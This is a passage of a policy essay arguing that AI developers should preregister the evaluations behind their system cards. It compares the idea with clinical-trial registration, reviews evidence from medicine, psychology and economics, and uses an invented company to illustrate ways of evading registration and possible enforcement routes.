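An auditor inside the company could look for unlisted runs in its computing records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception, and the paper describes the top two levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, an auditor could make an undisclosed run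 harder to hide but could not guarantee finding it.

### What happened when researchers tried a registration form

Hofman and colleagues designed their template for predictive models in general, including those that estimate who will develop a disease or how widely people will share a post. Their example of sharing posts shows how much a model's measured performance depends on the choice of question. A model can be nearly 100 per cent accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten reposts, largely because few posts do. When the task is to predict the number of reposts, the model explains only about 35 per cent of the variation. Someone who tries both could publish only the first result.

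The template has two parts. In the first, completed before training, researchers state their question, the outcome they will predict, the data, the metrics and the models they will use for comparison. In the second, completed before the final test, they describe the finished model, list any changes to the first part, and say whether they have used the test data. An AI developer could follow the same pattern by registering its suite during training and adding the exact checkpoint and settings just before the final tests.

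Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six PhD students in machine learning, in individual 90-minute sessions. They asked each student to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. Before the session, the students received data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could study each variable without learning which predictors worked.

Several students wrote down options instead of decisions, and the researchers had to remind them to choose. Some named a metric without saying whether they would report it for each class or as an overall average, a common omission in system cards. One student registered a method for filling in missing answers and later thought of a better one, but kept the original because it was the one on the form.

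The researchers also asked the students what they would do if the test score were disappointing. Although the researchers had just explained the purpose of registration, three students described going back to the test data in ways that could make the final score misleading if they did not report it fully. Five of the six students thought the form had benefits, but with so few participants and no comparison group, the trial cannot show that registration produces more accurate results. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the study, concludes in her blog post *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that "it's still an honor system".

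### Proposals for AI evaluators and auditors

PREP-Eval is the most complete of the newer proposals. It divides an evaluation into six phases. At the end of the third, before collecting any data, evaluators register a time-stamped plan. At the end of the sixth, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They can make the plan public or share it only with a review board or a trusted third party. Carro and colleagues prefer outside feedback at the registration stage, because registering a study that has already finished is risky when a reviewer might ask for changes.

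Carro and colleagues demonstrate their protocol on five published studies and one hypothetical case. They take three of these through all six phases and stop the other three at registration. Because the published studies predate the protocol, these examples show that the forms can describe an evaluation, but not how a team would behave while using them. Carro and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and say that it suits neither very short timelines nor routine tests with settled methods. Much of a system card reports routine tests run under a deadline. A developer could register each of those tests once, reuse the entry for each model, and write a new one only when the test changes.

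Official guidance is less specific. On 30 January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance for developers, businesses using AI and outside evaluators. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and it compares documenting criteria in advance with preregistration in science. The public could comment until 31 March. In July, guidance from a network of government bodies in ten jurisdictions still cited the initial draft. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published in August 2026, is a separate draft about designing assessments for particular uses.

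The July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), tells outside evaluators to specify what they are measuring before they run a test. They should acknowledge any aspects they exclude and measure the components of a skill separately where they can. If they adjust prompts or scoring during testing, they should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This covers most of what a registration needs, except the outside timestamp and the promise to report everything. The guidance does not cover tests of refusals or of how a model tends to behave, so it would not cover Larch's harm suite.

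Brundage and colleagues recommend registering an audit's questions, metrics and success criteria before the results are known, so that auditors cannot adjust their standards to fit what they find. They also want auditors to be free to widen an investigation when something unexpected appears. Auditors can do both if they label the additional tests as unplanned. But the recommendation covers the auditor's own protocol, so the developer's much larger internal suite could remain unregistered.

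PRML, a small open-source project, provides software for timestamping a test's terms in advance. The user enters nine items, including the metric, dataset and pass threshold, in a file with a fixed format. The software hashes the file and obtains a dated receipt from an independent authority. After the test, anyone can run a checker that returns "pass", "fail" or "tampered". The receipt shows that the threshold was set before the test, but the software does not yet have a standard way to link the receipt to evidence from the test run.

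### Who has registered an AI evaluation

Independent researchers have already registered evaluations of language models on public services. *IatroBench* used the Open Science Framework (a site where researchers deposit study plans), *norregel* used Zenodo, and the study of future models used AsPredicted. Two of the three disclose departures from their plans. All three are much smaller than the suite behind a system card, but they show that the basic procedure works.

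The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a government body using preregistration. Carro and colleagues report that the institute has said it uses the practice to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. This shows that a body testing leading models finds preregistration useful, but without a public plan, outsiders cannot compare the institute's reports with what it intended to test.

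No leading AI developer seems to have publicly registered the whole evaluation suite behind a system card before testing the model. Developers publish some thresholds in advance in their safety frameworks, but a threshold for biological risk does not commit a developer to publishing every biology score.

Reuel and colleagues found the preregistration field blank for every benchmark they surveyed, but evaluations may still be registered elsewhere. The team, which preregistered the literature review behind its own framework, deliberately left commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, which a card can link to. A developer could also have registered a plan privately, as PREP-Eval allows, and a reader who saw an empty field could not distinguish that from no registration.

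## Whether preregistration would work for AI developers

No leading AI developer appears to have registered a whole evaluation suite, so nobody can yet measure how registration affects system cards. Researchers have measured its effects in medicine, psychology and economics. Some results are encouraging, but most concern statistically significant findings, and omitting a safety category is a different problem.

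### What registration achieved in other fields

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They recorded whether each treatment had a significant effect on its trial's primary outcome.

| Published | Trials | Benefit | No significant effect | Harm | Registered before publication |
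|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) | 12 | 1 | None |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) | 22 | 1 | All |

Registration could explain the fall if investigators in the earlier trials had measured many things and presented the best result as the main one. Seven of the 30 earlier papers never specified a primary outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so almost half of those investigators might have reported a success if they could have chosen their main outcome afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether later trials had compared treatments with tougher alternatives, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60 per cent before 2000 and 64 per cent after).

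They say, however, that their design cannot show that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved by 2000, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The dates also make it hard to credit registration, because ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Investigators registered those trials before publishing them, but many had probably started before the registry opened.

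Psychologists have tried a stricter version of preregistration called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues thought that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain the gap. Another reason may be that researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. Ordinary preregistration, without the journal's promise to publish, has had more mixed results in psychology.

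The evidence from economics is the most useful for designing a registration form. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles about randomised trials. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis, or choosing among several, until a result is statistically significant. One way to detect it is to compare the number of results just on either side of the significance threshold, because a surplus on the significant side suggests that someone selected the results.

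Researchers had registered 83 of the trials in advance, and 44 of those also had a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses and how researchers will test them. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias. Trials with a plan showed less of both, at least around the 5 per cent significance threshold. The difference makes sense because the main economics registry requires very little detail and doesn't require a plan. An AI developer that registered only the name of its safety suite would probably achieve just as little.

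Economists who volunteer a detailed plan may be more careful in other ways, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory. It is also hard to prove when a plan was made. Brodeur and colleagues wrote their own plan after collecting the test statistics, and call their study exploratory because they cannot prove that they posted the plan before starting the analysis.

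Studies of registration in other fields have had conflicting results. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias in drug trials, which are probably the closest parallel to a company testing its own model. But Fang and Humphreys found no change in the pattern of results near significance thresholds after medical journals began to require registration. Franco and colleagues compared published social science experiments with their original questionnaires, which were kept in a database. About 40 per cent of the studies did not report every experimental condition, and about 70 per cent did not report every outcome. Keeping the questionnaires in a database had not prevented these omissions, but it allowed the researchers to find them.

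There is less evidence from machine learning. At workshops held with the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, reviewers judged research proposals before the authors ran the experiments. The authors were volunteers with no product launch to protect, so the workshops are weak evidence of what companies would do. When Hofman and colleagues tried their preregistration form with six PhD students, one realised he could not easily have registered his earlier work on language models, because he had been exploring without a fixed question. Another pointed out that researchers could lie about whether they had already experimented with the data. Jessica Hullman concluded that it would be dangerous to treat registration as a mark of good science.

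A system card can mislead by omitting evaluation categories even if every number in it is sound, so reducing false positives would not solve this problem. Preregistration could still help if developers kept omitting results, because readers could compare the report with the registered plan and confirm which results were missing.

### Where the comparison with clinical trials breaks down

A clinical trial has a clear starting point, because no results exist until patients enrol, but AI developers test successive checkpoints of a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that companies' policies typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. The release candidate will probably score about the same as a checkpoint from the week before, so if Larch, the invented company, registered a plan between the two, it would already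 have a good idea of the results.

Larch could avoid this with a standing plan, in which every category registered for one model carries over to the next unless Larch publicly retires it before training starts. To drop the self-harm category, Larch would then have to say so before it knew the new model's score. It would still know the old model's score, but so would everyone else if the last card had reported it.

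AI tests are also easy to repeat in private. Each of the heart trials cost more than $500,000 a year, and nobody could secretly rerun one until it gave a favorable result. A developer can rerun many safety tests overnight and report only the best score unless someone checks the log. But an auditor can also use reruns. If a registered score is missing, the auditor can ask Larch to run the test again under observation, which would be impossible with a five-year trial.

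Preregistration can work even when benchmarks saturate quickly. Developers may abandon a benchmark within months, but a registration only has to last until the card comes out, which took 17 days in Larch's sample entry. Even if Larch registers before training and the test becomes too easy in the meantime, it can report the score of 99, explain that the test is saturated, and leave it out of the next plan.

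Unlike patients in a clinical trial, who can't prepare for the primary outcome, a model can be trained for a test. Registering a test early gives the developer more time to do this, so the standing plan that solves the timing problem makes this one slightly worse. Registration changes little for tests the developer wrote itself, because it already knew what was in them. Some of the extra training would also be welcome, since a model that has had more practice with conversations about self-harm may handle them better, provided it has learned more than the wording of the test. To check whether it has, Larch could register the category before training and have an outside group write new questions afterwards.

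Some developers may object that naming a test would help attackers. This is a good reason to keep questions and detailed scores private, which a hash or an auditor makes possible, but a weak reason to hide whole categories. All but a few of the 12 company policies that METR compared in December 2025 openly name biological weapons or cyberattacks as threats, so an attacker would learn nothing from seeing "biology" in a registered plan.

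A more serious worry is that a company might treat its plan as the limit of what it has to report. If testers discover two days before launch that Larch's model is very good at helping stalkers find people, and the plan doesn't cover surveillance, Larch should still report the finding and label it as unplanned. Investigators in clinical trials also have to report unexpected serious side effects. A registration rule for AI should therefore treat the plan as the minimum a card must contain and require developers to include any serious danger outside the plan.

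Brodeur and colleagues describe a proposal in economics for researchers to publish a short report that follows the original plan as far as possible, and a separate paper that may depart from it. An AI developer could similarly print every registered figure in a plain appendix and use the rest of the card for whatever turned out to matter most.

Finally, medical journals could announce that they would refuse unregistered trials, but developers publish system cards on their own websites, without a journal to refuse them. This may matter less than it seems, because COMPare found that journals applied their own standards poorly. It also makes responsibility for omissions clearer, since a trial may be missing because a journal rejected it, while nobody can reject a developer's system card.

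A psychologist who submits a plan for a registered report can get guaranteed publication in return, but AI developers have no comparable reward. Larch would get only some extra credibility, and it would risk looking worse than a rival that registered nothing and left out its bad scores. This is the main reason to doubt that leading developers will register complete suites voluntarily.

### Ways round a registration

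A developer that registers under pressure may look for ways to comply without giving much away.

| Way round | What Larch might do | Rule that would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague entry | Register "tests for harmful content" | Reject entries that lack a version, categories, metric and settings |
| Too many entries | Register 2,000 figures and lose the bad ones among routine gaps | Publish all the figures in a data file and give a reason for each gap |
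| Registration after pilot runs | Find the weak categories first, then leave them out of the plan | Carry over the last plan and log every run |
| Late amendment | Withdraw self-harm once testing has begun | Allow comments and additions after the first run, but no deletions |
| Empty explanation | Omit ten scores "for methodological reasons" | Show an auditor the scores and publish the auditor's view of the reason |
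| Favourable list | Never register self-harm at all | Have an outside body set minimum categories |
| Change of label | Call a new model an update and register nothing | Apply the rule to every model that customers can use |

Vague entries are the best-documented problem with preregistration, and evidence from economics suggests they can remove most of its benefit. The vagueness isn't always evasive. Microsoft, for example, says it uses qualitative thresholds for dangerous capabilities because they are more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. Such thresholds may be sensible for deciding how to protect a model, but an auditor can't match them to a number in a card. The registration form would need to list a specific test under each threshold, even if the final judgement also depended on other evidence.

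Pilot runs also have legitimate uses. A small trial may show that the grading software rejects correct answers, and Larch shouldn't have to run the full test with broken software. PREP-Eval, by Carro and colleagues, places pilots after registration, so that any fix is a documented change to the plan. An auditor could then see that Larch had fixed its grader and ask why the same amendment removed a category.

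A developer could hide an omission by flooding the registry, because evaluations often go wrong for ordinary reasons and leave registered figures unreported. If Larch registered 2,000 figures and 5 per cent of them failed to appear, an auditor would have 100 gaps to investigate, and the self-harm score might be one of them. The auditor should start with missing categories and missing figures that were in the last card, and leave gaps in single settings of minor tests until later.

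Requiring developers to register their plans honestly cannot stop them from choosing a favourable list of evaluation categories. Larch can leave self-harm out of all its plans and still follow them perfectly, so someone other than Larch has to decide that self-harm belongs on the list.

### A fixed suite or an auditor with the run logs

An outside body could remove the developer's choice of evaluations by setting a fixed suite for everyone. Hofman and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in machine learning competitions, called the common task framework. The organiser publishes training data, keeps the test answers secret and scores each team's predictions. For AI safety, an outside body could choose the categories, hold the questions and run the tests on every new model.

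A developer could also give an auditor its full log of evaluation runs. This would be the closest equivalent to the FDA's files on antidepressants, because the auditor could see results the developer never meant to publish. The table compares both alternatives with registration, assuming that the log is complete and that the outside suite includes self-harm.

| What Larch does | Registered plan | Fixed suite run by outsiders | Auditor with the log |
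|---|---|---|---|
| Registers self-harm, tests it and omits the score | Gap visible to everyone | Readers get an outside score | Auditor sees Larch's score |
| Tests self-harm without registering it | Nothing visible | Readers get an outside score | Auditor sees Larch's score |
| Never tests self-harm | Gap visible only if registered | Readers get an outside score | Auditor sees that no run exists |
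| Tests ten times and reports the best score | Nothing visible if Larch hides the other runs | Readers get a score that Larch did not select | Auditor sees all ten scores |

A fixed suite does best in this table because the table is about a category the suite covers. It would not help with a danger that the outside body had not thought of or that arises in only one company's product. The body would also have to replace its tests as models mastered them, and it would need access to model versions without safeguards. Developers would still run many private tests and could withhold the results.

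The log has the opposite weakness, because it may contain thousands of runs, including crashed jobs, experiments with prompts and tests of checkpoints that the developer abandoned. An auditor who finds an unpublished self-harm score of 71 in the log cannot easily tell whether Larch suppressed it or was just checking that the software worked. The FDA could make such judgments because companies had given it their planned analyses as well as their data. The public also has to trust the auditor's account of what the log contains, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors cannot yet rule out deception.

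Registration is worth having even if one of the alternatives is available, because it is the only one of the three that lets any reader find a gap without access to the model or the company's computers. It also gives an auditor a plan to compare with the log. Registration can't prevent a developer from choosing a favourable plan, but a short list of compulsory categories set by an outside body would address that. Such a list would be easier to maintain than a complete suite, because categories such as self-harm will still need testing after any particular set of questions is out of date.

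### Who could enforce it

Medical journals had leverage because investigators wanted to publish in them. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be large customers. A school system could refuse to buy Larch's model unless Larch had registered a self-harm test and reported the score. Owners of private benchmarks also have some leverage because they can set conditions for using their questions, as ARC Prize does for data retention. But neither customers nor benchmark owners can easily see a company's internal runs or make it cover subjects outside their own interests, so a complete system would probably need government help.

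The AI laws now in force or about to take effect require only part of what preregistration would. California's SB 53, in a passage METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They report their assessments to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

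New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

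| Measure | Main reporting duties | Closest it comes to exposing an omitted result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Safety framework; summaries of catastrophic risk assessments; incident reports | Readers can compare the summary with the framework |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Readers can compare a card with the framework |
| SB 315, Illinois | Independent audits every year from 2028 | An auditor might see unpublished results |
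| Code of Practice, EU | Measurable risk levels; report to the AI Office | Officials can ask about gaps in the report |

None of these duties requires a developer to publish every evaluation result. A summary can be accurate and still leave out a weak subcategory, and incident reports cover failures that have already happened. The focus on catastrophic risk also excludes much of what an ordinary system card covers. Larch's self-harm score, for example, would probably fall outside SB 53 however bad it was.

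SB 53 may nevertheless give registration some legal force, because a developer must "write, implement, comply with," and publish its framework. If a company promised in its framework to register its tests for catastrophic risk and report every result, breaking that promise could also break the law. Developers that promised more would face more legal risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less. Comparing successive cards also puts the most open developers at a disadvantage.

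The Illinois audits could matter more if auditors can inspect the run log as well as the framework and the card. They could then report how many results are missing, even if the scores have to stay private. Without the log, they will find roughly what any careful reader would.

### What a reporting duty achieves without penalties

US clinical trial law shows what might happen if AI developers had a clear duty to report but little reason to fear punishment. A 2007 act requires sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. Detailed rules did not take effect until 2017, and they allow fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial.

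In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked every trial they could identify as due to report results under the new rules by 16 September 2019.

| Results posted | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not at all | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| All due trials | 4,209 | 100% |

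The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4 per cent of its own trials on time. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines, but they found no record that the FDA had ever imposed one. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance.

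The law may still have helped. A 2015 audit found that sponsors had posted results for only 38.3 per cent of the trials it examined, but the law did not cover some of those trials, so the true improvement is uncertain.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines later petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices, the warning letters that come before a formal notice of noncompliance, arguing that publicity might make enforcement more effective (FDA reply, 2024). The agency agreed to publish the letters but refused to start imposing fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

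The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results. This is lower than the 36.2 per cent from 2019, but the two analyses selected trials differently, so the drop is weak evidence of progress. The FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March 2026.

The FDA still rarely takes formal action. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no fine for any of the eight, although six had a response letter dated about three and a half to ten months after the notice. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters, sent in October to Duchesnay and Addex.

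The FDA's commissioner blamed companies for suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, thought this might be true in a few cases, but that most failures to report came from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer existed. AI developers often reorganise their teams and work to tight launch dates, so a registration system would catch many administrative mistakes as well as any concealment. Requiring a named person to be responsible for each registered figure would prevent some of those mistakes and make the rest easier to explain.

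Posting results in a registry does not ensure that the published paper will match them. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and early 2017. In 74 per cent of them, at least one result in the registry differed from the paper. If AI developers published registered results in a separate file, somebody would still have to compare that file with the card.

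Compliance was much better among trials that companies used to win drug approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared trials of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions before and after the 2007 act applied.

| Trials supporting FDA approval | Before the act applied | After |
|---|---|---|
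| Registered | 65 of 101 (64%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Results posted | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Trials without a positive result that went unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Trials without a positive result that authors published misleadingly | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The numbers in the last two rows are small, and companies that win approval tend to be experienced. But these companies wanted approval from the agency that enforced the law, while most sponsors in DeVito's larger sample may have had less at stake. This suggests that AI developers would be more likely to report complete results if a sale, a contract or permission to release the model depended on it.

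Enforcement should also be easier for AI because there are few leading developers. The FDA has thousands of trials to follow, while a small team could check every major system card by hand. DeVito and colleagues run a public website, updated daily, that lists each overdue trial and its sponsor. Once developers had registered their suites, anyone could build a similar site for system cards, listing each missing result and how long it had been overdue.
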